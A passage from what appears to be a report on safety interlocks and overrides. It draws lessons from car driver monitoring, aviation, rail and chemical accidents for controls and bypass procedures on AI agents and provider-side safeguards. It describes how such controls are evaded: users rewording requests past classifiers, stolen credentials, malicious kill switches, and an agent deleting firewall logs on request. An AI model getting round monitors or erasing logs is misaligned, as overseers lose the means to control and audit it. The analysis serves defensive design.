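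A camera facing the driver provides more direct evidence of attention because it can track the head and eyes. But NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that this method has gaps too. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. The crashes killed three people, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

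In San Antonio, Texas, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced up three times, for at most 0.4 seconds each. These glances were too short for him to notice the car ahead, but each one reset the timer for the next warning. In Philadelphia, the software recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen when she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same position, and the software consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. Alcohol and speeding also contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

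Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that met this standard would probably have given him an extra warning. That warning might not have helped, because he looked away again after both of the warnings he did receive, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

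### From a reminder to a lockout

Drivers can ignore a warning, so many systems eventually act on their own. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, describes how a 2020 Tesla Model 3 did this. The car first showed an icon and a flashing blue light, with a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added more visual and audible alarms. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop, switched Autopilot off and kept it off for the rest of the trip.

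The reminders are soft stops, since a driver can dismiss them with a small movement of the wheel, and the lockout is a hard stop. If the car locks a driver out by mistake, the driver only has to steer by hand. Stopping the car is riskier, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit. Stopping is still probably safer than carrying on at full speed with nobody watching.

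### From the manual to built-in checks

Tesla at first relied heavily on telling drivers what to do. At the NTSB's 2017 hearing on the Williston crash, chairman Robert Sumwalt read out contradictory instructions from Tesla's manual on using the automation. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) also reports that the NTSB praised Tesla's improvements since the crash, but thought drivers could still turn the automation on where it might be unsafe. Tesla replied that it would evaluate the recommendations and keep making it "extremely clear" that customers had to stay attentive.

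The NTSB asked six carmakers to go beyond clear instructions and build in safeguards against using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. It also asked them to find a better way of monitoring drivers than steering force alone. Ford, which did not yet make cars with partial automation, later built a similar safeguard into BlueCruise. Its hands-free mode works only on roads that Ford has designated, so a driver who ignores the manual still cannot turn it on elsewhere.

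One company sold a device called the Autopilot Buddy to drivers who wanted less monitoring. It disabled the Tesla feature that checked for hands on the wheel, and the company marketed it as a "nag reduction device". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in June 2018. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) explains that the agency regulates add-on devices as motor vehicle equipment. The agency can therefore act against sellers, but this does little to stop a driver from improvising a weight for the wheel at home.

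In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the NTSB's investigation. The NTSB treated such driver behaviour as something designers should plan for. According to the safety magazine ISHN, its recommendations included standards for driver monitoring that account for foreseeable misuse, a concept also used in European product law. It also wanted an evaluation of whether the foreseeable misuse of Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk.

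The United States still had no such standards when the NTSB reported on the Ford crashes in March 2026. The NTSB had asked SAE International, an engineering body, to help write them, but according to NHTSA, SAE had shown little interest. NHTSA was continuing its own research. The NTSB therefore replaced its earlier recommendation with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

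### Tesla's recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. The regulator, NHTSA, quotes Tesla as accepting in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Most recalls concern a part that breaks, but this one concerned a working system that made misuse too easy, even though Tesla had told drivers to pay attention.

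Tesla's remedy was a software update that added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and when they used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could also lose the use of Autosteer. But according to the Tesla news site Teslarati, part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could reverse it. In its investigation, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part.

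NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 updated cars had crashed by then. This number can't show whether the update worked, because it doesn't account for how far the updated cars had driven or how often they would have crashed without it. NHTSA's own tests are more informative. With the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. A driver who covered the camera could therefore avoid at least some of the stricter supervision.

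By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its inquiry.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards against a blocked camera or drivers who use sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection. The videos are evidence that some people still get past the monitoring, though they can't show how many do.

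NHTSA also has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still needs a driver's supervision. One concerns how the system performs in poor visibility and whether it warns drivers, and the other concerns traffic violations and crashes. Neither is mainly about whether drivers pay attention.

### Rating the safeguards

In March 2024, IIHS began rating how well partial automation guards against misuse and inattention. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine automakers. One was rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". The table shows the four categories most relevant to driver monitoring and to locking other controls in place.

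| Category | What IIHS wants | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera or face, eyes off the road, and hands that are not ready to steer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | Slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
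| Safety features | Run only with seat belts fastened and with automatic braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

IIHS also checked whether drivers stayed involved in decisions such as changing lanes. Lexus Teammate ranked first overall. In one test, it began alerting the driver 4 seconds after they looked away and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Two Genesis systems and another Lexus system took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored their alerts. Both Tesla systems were rated "poor", but they ran software from before the recall, so their ratings can't be used to judge the remedy. IIHS's ratings page still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026.

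A good score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work on the road. Ford's two systems scored highest in driver monitoring and earned "good" for reminders, and the cars IIHS rated were the same model as those in the fatal crashes. The test did show that BlueCruise failed to notice when a driver was holding a block the size of a phone. But a test in which the driver deliberately keeps looking away will not reveal that a monitor's timer resets after a 0.4-second glance back at the road.

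Under the last category in the table, drivers must not be able to switch off automatic emergency braking while the automation is running. Ford let drivers do this, which the NTSB called a safety risk. Neither Ford driver had switched it off, and the crashes were probably beyond what the braking system could handle. The NTSB still recommended that Ford keep the braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers are more likely to be inattentive then.

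### What drivers learn from reminders

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people, none of whom had used partial automation before, as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, which disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Twelve of the lockouts involved the same driver, so they evidently did not change everyone's behavior.

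Between the first week and the fourth, drivers learned when to nudge the wheel to keep reminders from escalating. The rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, but this did not mean that drivers were more attentive. The rate of first reminders rose by 26%, and in the seconds around each alert drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than before. A company that asked the clerk supervising an invoice agent to click a button every ten minutes could expect a similar result.

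The study had no comparison group that drove without reminders, so it can't show that the reminders were useless. The drivers might have paid even less attention without them.

A companion study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. One group drove after Volvo updated its attention reminders, and was distracted more than 30% of the time with the automation on. For this group, the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, so they could not tell what effect the update had.

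More training would probably not solve this. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the Ford crashes or in the partial-automation crashes it had investigated earlier. In its view, experience can even make drivers less careful, because they learn to trust the system on easy stretches of road.

The NTSB prefers designs that keep the driver involved, such as shared steering, which lets the driver make small corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers of such cars are more inclined to take an active part in driving. The car may keep to the centre of its lane less precisely, but the NTSB thinks this helps, because a driver who can feel the imperfections is less likely to rely on the system completely. Shared steering follows the hierarchy of controls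 because it reduces inattention instead of warning about it.

### Is there any effect on crashes?

Drivers who pay more attention should crash less, but none of these studies measured whether they did. Most of the crash research is about partial automation itself, and it has found little evidence that the automation makes driving safer.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crash rates for Nissan Rogues with and without partial automation. On the limited-access roads where people are meant to use the system, cars that had it were in 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than cars with only automatic emergency braking. On roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom turn it on, the difference was larger, at 43%. Something else about the cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. For example, the cars with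 partial automation generally had better headlights. Partial automation in BMWs was not associated with significantly fewer crashes.

The evidence is much better for automatic braking, which can prevent a crash even if the driver never looks up. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither.

The closest thing to a test of whether attention warnings reduce crashes is an analysis of insurance claims for Mazdas, *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS. Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?* reports that Mazda's Driver Attention Alert showed little measurable effect. But the alert starts working only after about 20 minutes at speeds between 41 and 86 mph, so it could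 not have prevented most parking and city collisions. It also differs from the systems that monitor drivers during partial automation, and the effect of those systems on crashes remains unknown.

### Would drivers just switch it off?

A carmaker can object that stricter monitoring will backfire because constant alerts will annoy drivers, who will then switch the assistance off and lose whatever protection it gives. The Tesla study supports the claim that alerts annoy drivers, since a warning every three miles, half the time when the driver already has a hand on the wheel, would irritate almost anyone.

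The second step is less certain. Drivers covered 88% more miles with Ford's BlueCruise in 2025 than in 2024, according to Autoblog's *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging*, even though the system watches them with a camera. But Ford may have had more equipped cars on the road, so the increase doesn't show that nobody gave up on the feature. In IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), a survey of more than 1,000 drivers, people preferred automation with safeguards. Their answers may not predict how they would react to the tenth alert of a journey, however. Annoyed drivers might also keep the assistance and get rid of the monitor, as the Autopilot Buddy suggests.

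The last step of this objection is the weakest, because if partial automation does not prevent crashes, a driver who stops using it loses some comfort and little or no safety. The objection would be more serious if people also switched off automatic braking, but IIHS finds that most drivers leave such features on because the features intervene only when danger arises. The sensible response to annoying alerts is to make them more accurate, for instance by not warning drivers who are clearly watching the road.

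After the NTSB's findings, Ford stressed that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and pointed to the role of alcohol, ArcaMax reports. Both points are fair, but drunk and distracted drivers are among the people driver monitoring is meant to detect.

Drivers would have more reason to object to a monitor that stopped them from driving at all, as the seat-belt interlock on American cars did in 1974. Someone locked out of Autopilot can still drive home. A company could treat its clerk similarly, by occasionally adding a fake payment to the queue and withdrawing batch approval for the day if the clerk approves it. The clerk could still pay the invoices, but more slowly.

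## What goes wrong when a control cannot be overridden, and how can it be lifted safely?

Unlike the Autopilot lockout, some locked controls leave people with no easy way to carry on. The hospital block on two drugs delayed treatment for four patients, and accident investigators have found worse cases. The chemical industry has long had to switch off safety devices for repairs and emergencies. It has developed rules for doing this, and accidents have happened when people ignored them.

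### A door that kept out the captain

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit and could not get back in. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the French air accident investigators' report, explains how the door worked.

Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this aircraft, typing the normal code on a keypad outside set off a one-second buzzer, and a pilot could then unlock the door with a switch. In case the pilots fell unconscious, an emergency code sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody inside responded, unlocked the door for five seconds. But a pilot could move the switch to "lock", which cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. This setting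 keeps out a hijacker who has learned the code, but it also keeps out a captain who has left the cockpit.

About half a minute after the captain left, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The captain had been gone about four minutes when the cockpit door buzzer sounded. Over the next six and a half minutes, the cockpit recorder picked up calls from the cabin, knocking and then violent blows on the door. The door's lock had a time limit, but the person inside could renew it as often as he liked.

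The BEA traced the problem to an assumption that any threat would come from outside the cockpit. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," it wrote. Although this was one of the worst accidents involving a lock, the BEA still thought the lock was worth having and did not recommend a different door. It considered fingerprint readers, a key for the pilot who leaves, and moving the door back so that the toilet would be on the pilots' side. In its view, each idea either weakened security or added cost for little or no security benefit, and an attack during a flight was a greater threat than a pilot's suicide. That judgement is difficult to check, because nobody can count the hijackings that the doors have prevented.

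Shortly after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door, and their presence might discourage a suicidal pilot. The BEA saw the benefit but noted that in earlier events a second pilot's presence had not prevented suicide. It also warned that letting another person into the cockpit could create new security risks.

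A company that locks the controls on its AI agents also has to guess where the threat will come from. If only the chief administrator can change the monitoring policy, careless clerks can't weaken it. But an administrator who is stealing from the company, or a thief with the administrator's password, could use the same lock to stop anyone else from changing the policy.

### Automation that acted on a false reading

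Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to keep the nose from rising too steeply. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Unlike the locked cockpit door, MCAS could be overridden. Pilots could switch off the motor it used, but this helped only if they recognised the problem and acted quickly. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions", but according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the accident pilots did not respond that way. Aerospace America reports that the simulator tests looked at MCAS's movements without regard to their cause, and so left out alerts such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn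 of a stall. The real crews had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were going off at once.

AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that pilots on an earlier flight of the same Lion Air plane used the correct procedure, while those on the flight that crashed did not. The Ethiopian pilots switched the system off, but the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust its trim by hand, so they switched it on again. An off switch is of limited use if people can't do the job themselves afterwards. Similarly, a company whose agent has paid every invoice for two years may switch it off and find that nobody remembers how to run the payments.

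The 737 MAX is therefore an argument against both automation that people struggle to overrule and relying on a procedure to make up for a bad design. Boeing's redesign limited the software. Shepardson (2019) reports that an official of the US aviation regulator told Congress the new MCAS could not operate if its two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It could also act only once, unless the problem had been completely resolved.

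Designers could limit an AI monitoring layer in a similar way. For instance, the monitor could require two independent signs of fraud before it blocks a whole day's payments. If a person has investigated a payment and released it, the monitor should not block it again on the same evidence.

### A car that would not start

A control can also work technically but fail because people won't tolerate it. In the early 1970s, NHTSA wanted cars to have protection that required nothing of the driver, mainly air bags. When these were delayed, it turned to the ignition interlock as a stopgap, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). Cars of the 1974 model year would start only if front-seat occupants had fastened their belts.

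Marist Poll reports that belt use was higher in cars with the seat belt interlock than in cars with reminders or neither. But only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time, so the interlock forced most drivers to do something they weren't used to before every trip. Congress received many angry letters and ended the requirement in 1974.

Congress also limited what NHTSA could require in place of the interlock. Earlier cars had a reminder that drivers could silence permanently by leaving the belt buckled or pulled out, and the backlash against the interlock kept the regulator from requiring anything much better. Some thirty years later, with about 42,000 people dying on American roads each year, NHTSA could still require only a chime lasting four to eight seconds, although limited research suggested that better reminders increased belt use, as the Transportation Research Board reported.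 Nobody knows how many lives better reminders would have saved.

People seem to object less to some controls than to others. In a much later IIHS survey, more than 80% of people favoured stronger seat-belt reminders and only 32% favoured an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. More than half would support an interlock on the gearshift, which lets the engine start but keeps the driver from driving off.

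Employees annoyed by a lock on an AI agent may complain to a manager who can remove the whole monitoring layer, or they may quietly switch to another tool. Their company can reduce this risk by locking only the controls on actions that staff recognise as dangerous. It can also let the agent keep preparing invoices while a payment waits for approval, much as the gearshift interlock lets the engine run.

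### A kill switch in the wrong hands

A remote kill switch is attractive to an attacker because whoever controls it can stop work in many places at once. In 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to get into a system for immobilising the cars of customers who had fallen behind on their payments. The equipment worked as designed, and more than a hundred drivers found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop.

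A thief with the right password could use a company-wide kill switch to halt all of a business's AI agents, then demand money to stop doing it. If a monitor triggers the switch automatically, the thief may not need a password. Dozens of fake invoices that look like an attack could make the monitor shut down the invoice agent, leaving real suppliers unpaid.

A central control can also fail without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The update reached these machines through one channel, as a provider's command to stop a widely used AI model would. If a hospital, a port and a bank all depend on that model, a fault in the bank's agent could lead the provider to cut off all three. The technical danger is the same whether the provider or a government orders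 the stop.

The best protection against malicious stops is to make most stops small, such as a pause for one agent. A company-wide stop is harder to protect, because requiring two people to start it would hamper a thief using a stolen account but would also delay the stop when agents were doing damage. One compromise is to let one authorised person stop everything at once and let any two others lift the stop after checking that it is safe to resume. If they find that the stop was malicious, they also suspend the account that ordered it. A thief could then interrupt the work but would have trouble keeping it stopped.

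Critical services also need another way to run. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations should keep a recent copy of the schedule outside the agent's system and have staff who know how to work from it.

### Lifting an interlock with permission

Chemical plants rely on interlocks, but sometimes have to switch one off. A sensor may break and give a false reading, or workers may need to test a valve that the interlock holds shut. In an authorised bypass, a rule sets who may switch the interlock off, for how long and with what substitute protection.

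Suppose a broken pressure sensor triggers an interlock that keeps a pump from starting. The technician fills in a permit with the interlock's name and the reason for bypassing it, and a manager signs it. A worker watches a separate pressure gauge, ready to stop the pump by hand. The permit expires at the end of the shift. Until then, a light on the control panel and a note in the shift log show everyone that the interlock is off. Once the technician has replaced the sensor, a second person simulates high pressure to check that the interlock works again.

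The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2007) describes similar rules in its report on an explosion at a plastics factory. The industry guidance it cites calls for a formal policy, monitoring while the interlock is off, a check that the bypass method is suitable, a time limit, and notice to everyone affected. After the explosion, the company's other plants required every bypass to have a written permit signed by a manager, alternative safeguards, and a new review every 24 hours.

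The last check, that the control has been restored, is easy to neglect. Most of the German workers who had disabled a machine guard for one task did not restore it before normal production resumed. At the plastics factory, the wooden blocks used to keep the water sprays from going off during maintenance hung beside the valves, and no procedure controlled their use, so somebody could have left one in place for months.

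### An air hose and a verbal rule

The Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC in large reactors from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. An interlock held each reactor's bottom valve shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 pounds per square inch. But in some emergencies workers needed to open the valve under pressure to let the contents spread into an empty reactor, so a previous owner had added a bypass, an air hose that a worker could connect directly to the valve. The rules required a supervisor's permission to use it, but the supervisor did not have to be present.

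On 23 April 2004, a worker cleaning one reactor apparently went by mistake to the reactor in the same position in the next group, which was full and running. The valve would not open. The CSB concluded that the worker probably thought it was faulty and used the air hose to force it open. The reactor emptied onto the floor, and the vapour exploded, killing five people and seriously injuring three.

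The interlock had correctly kept the valve closed, but nothing at the valve showed the worker why it would not open. The pressure readings were upstairs, and workers on the lower level did not normally carry radios. Connecting the bypass hose was easier than climbing the stairs to ask. The bypass gave no signal when used, so other staff who tried to stop the leak did not know that anyone had used it and probably took the leak for a malfunction.

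The company and its predecessor had plenty of warning. In 1992, a safety review recommended that a supervisor be present for every bypass and that the air hose require a supervisor's key. Neither change was made on the hose. About two months before the explosion, another worker used the hose without permission and caused a smaller release. Managers retrained the staff and set 1 April as the deadline for a new design. They held several meetings but could not agree on one, and the old hose was still there three weeks after the deadline.

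Requiring two people does not always solve the problem. At the company's plant in Delaware City in 2005, two locks secured each reactor's bottom valve, and two workers each held one key. One worker had to stay in the control room, so the policy was for that worker to hand their key to the other. The other worker, now deciding alone, took both keys to the wrong reactor and opened its valve.

Managers may also know about a bypass and allow it without substitute protection. ISHN reports that before a 2008 explosion at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia, workers bypassed an interlock, as they had in earlier operations, with managers' knowledge. CSB (2017) records a recommendation that Bayer's hazard reviews specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards.

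### A train with its warning system off

A bypass that the rules allow can still leave people unprotected. On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people.

British trains had an automatic warning system that sounded a horn in the cab as the train approached a caution or stop signal, and applied the brakes if the driver did not acknowledge it. On one train, the system in the leading cab was faulty, and staff had isolated it. The train also had a newer system that could have stopped it automatically, but this was switched off. The driver was alone in the cab and missed two caution signals before the red one.

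Isolating a faulty warning system can be reasonable, because otherwise it may brake the train unnecessarily. But the train then carried passengers at full speed across most of the width of southern Britain with no substitute for the system. A second person in the cab could have called out the signals, or the company could have lowered the speed limit or taken the train out of service early in the journey. A court later fined the train company £1.5 million for having no system to prevent long journeys with the warning equipment off.

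People may also switch off more than they intend. In 2015, the crew of a steam-hauled charter train in Wiltshire isolated the same kind of warning system to override an automatic brake application. This also disabled a second system, which should have braked the train when it later passed a red signal. Similarly, a company that turns off a log because it slows an agent down may also silence an alarm that depends on the log.

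### An emergency route for AI controls

These accidents suggest some rules for lifting a locked control on an AI system.

| Rule | An accident that shows the need | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve | At Illiopolis, one worker could use the hose alone | Neither approver is the person asking, and the agent cannot ask or approve |
| The bypass ends by itself | At Southall, the train stayed in service with its warning system off | The control comes back on after a few hours unless two people approve an extension |
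| Others can see it | At Illiopolis, nobody could tell that the hose was in use | A notice appears on every supervisor's screen, and the log goes to a system the approvers cannot edit |
| It covers as little as possible | In Wiltshire, isolating one system disabled another | The approvers lift one rule for named actions and test what else depends on it |
| Nobody can veto it alone | On the Germanwings flight, one pilot could keep refusing entry | If one approver refuses or does not answer, the request goes to a reserve |
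| The block gives its reason | At Illiopolis, the worker probably took a working interlock for a fault | The message names the rule and the evidence that set it off |

Two approvals are worth having only if the second person checks the request separately. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts one bad request in five. If they judge independently, both will accept only one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), but if the second trusts the first, the rate stays at one in five. The software can help by giving them different questions, such as whether the work is urgent and whether the substitute protection is in place. Each should also approve from their own account, so that one cannot lend the other a key.

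An override that expires automatically can cause problems if the control comes back on halfway through a task. The system should warn people beforehand, let the current step finish and block any new one.

Companies also have to decide what happens when no approver can be reached. For invoices, the block can usually stay on until morning. For an agent that manages oxygen supplies in a hospital, waiting could kill someone, so staff need a way to take over by hand without lifting any control on the agent. Another option is to let a request succeed after a short delay unless somebody refuses it, as with the cockpit door's emergency code. This suits cases where the most likely problem is that nobody is available, but an attacker could exploit it by making the request at night, when nobody is likely to be there to refuse it.

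Any emergency route gives attackers another way to get past the control, and they will try to use it by inventing emergencies. Narrow permissions limit what they can gain. Frequent use is also a bad sign, because approvers who handle ten urgent requests a day will probably start approving them without much thought, as developers do with permission prompts.

### When the monitor blocks the month's payments

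Suppose the company's monitoring layer blocks any payment to a supplier whose account number has changed in the past 30 days, a sensible defence against fraud. Then two banks merge, and 240 of the company's suppliers get new account numbers. When the invoice agent submits their payments on the last working day of the month, the monitor blocks them all. One of the suppliers, a haulage firm, warns that it will stop deliveries on Monday if it has not been paid.

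The clerk first pauses the agent so that it does not look for another way to pay. The block message gives the recent account changes as the reason, so the clerk can see that the monitor is working but its rule does not fit the situation. The clerk compares the new numbers with a list that the merged bank sent directly to the company, and finds that 237 match and three do not.

The clerk asks for a bypass covering only the 237 matching payments, with the accounts and amounts fixed. The bypass lifts only the rule about recent changes, and the spending limits and the log stay on. A finance manager confirms that the invoices are due. A security officer gets the list from the bank separately, repeats the comparison and checks that the request covers nothing else. To make up for the lifted rule, staff phone the ten suppliers owed the most, using numbers already on file, and the agent pays in batches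 of 50. After the first batch, it waits until the bank confirms that the money reached the right accounts.

The bypass is set to expire after four hours, but the finance manager ends it early, once the fifth and last batch has gone through. The security officer then submits a test payment to a recently changed account that the company owns. The monitor should block it. If it doesn't, the agent stays paused until somebody finds out why. The next day, an auditor who had no part in the decision reads the log, which the company keeps on a separate system.

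Two of the three remaining payments turn out to have typing errors. The third account belongs to a fraudster who requested a change during the merger, hoping it would go unnoticed among the others. The agent would have paid the fraudster too if the clerk had been able to switch the monitor off for the afternoon. With a block that nobody could lift, 237 suppliers would have waited up to a month for their money. Before the next payment run, the company changes the rule so that the monitor checks new account numbers against the bank's list, and nobody needs the bypass for this reason again.

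## How can a control be put beyond the operator's reach?

The clerk could not switch off the monitor that blocked the month's payments, so the company had to decide which payments to release. To keep a control out of someone's reach like this, a designer has to put it where that person cannot change it. The options depend on who holds the system. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can keep a control out of reach of all its customers, and a company that runs its own agents can keep one out of reach of most of its staff. It is much harder to keep a control out of reach of an operator that has its own copy of the model.

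### Controls on the provider's computers

When the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can check every request and answer. The customer cannot disable these checks by editing a file or stopping a program, whatever rights its administrators have on their own machines.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while Mythos is only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. In Fable 5, the version from June 2026, separate programs called classifiers looked for cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, although the underlying model was far better at them.

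Anthropic sorts the requests it blocks by whether defenders have a use for them. Hardly anybody needs to write ransomware for a good purpose, so Anthropic does not grant exemptions for it through its ordinary application process. Testing whether an attacker could exploit a security flaw is also risky, but defenders have to do it, so they can apply for an exemption.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a large-scale authorised bypass, in which approved users get a model with relaxed safeguards and monitoring serves as the substitute protection. An organisation proves its identity, describes its work and attests to its own security measures, and Anthropic places it in one of three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every new organisation together. An approved company needs separate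 permission to use the relaxed model in work for its customers, who may receive a finished report but may not send the model requests. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any user's access, and by default it keeps records of use to look for misuse. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and gives them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

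No one at the customer, including its chief executive, can disable these safeguards. But a user can still try to word a request so that a classifier misses it, and anyone who steals an approved customer's credentials gets the relaxed version. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. Until then, the keys expire every seven days.

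The provider can still switch the safeguards off, and only the provider can correct them when they block too much. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in testing this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The safeguards had affected everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, and a clinic asking them could not have changed the setting itself.

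A government order can also lead a provider to shut off its models. Fortune (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from supplying them to foreign nationals. Even customers that had followed every rule lost the models for more than two weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls.

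### Who sees the provider's alerts

A provider that monitors its customers has to keep some of their data, because misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts that look harmless individually. Banks and hospitals often cannot allow this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company announced in September 2026. The records stay in the customer's cloud account, under encryption keys the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse. Any alert goes to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee reads the records.

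This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, who cannot turn off detection that Anthropic runs. It is weaker if the dishonest employees are on the team that receives the alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI has been testing an alternative in which OpenAI itself would receive a narrowly defined safety signal, without seeing the underlying prompts or answers. A customer would find it harder to ignore an alert that OpenAI also has, but would have to accept that a supplier knows something went wrong.

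None of this restrains the provider's own employees, who also run agents and may be able to change the monitoring. In October 2026, a review by the evaluation group METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring to cover more.

### Agents that a company runs itself

A company that runs its own agents also writes the controls, so somebody on its staff can always change them. The practical aim is to prevent any one person from changing them alone, and to prevent the agent from changing them at all.

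The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice on this from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, followed it with its own interim advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC warned organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent's software, because people can get round them.

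Denying staff access to a control achieves little if they can ask an agent to change it for them. The agencies are mainly concerned with agents that misbehave or that an attacker manipulates, but one of their examples shows this problem. A company has an agent that installs security updates, and gives it permission to change files almost anywhere. An employee with no special rights asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs.

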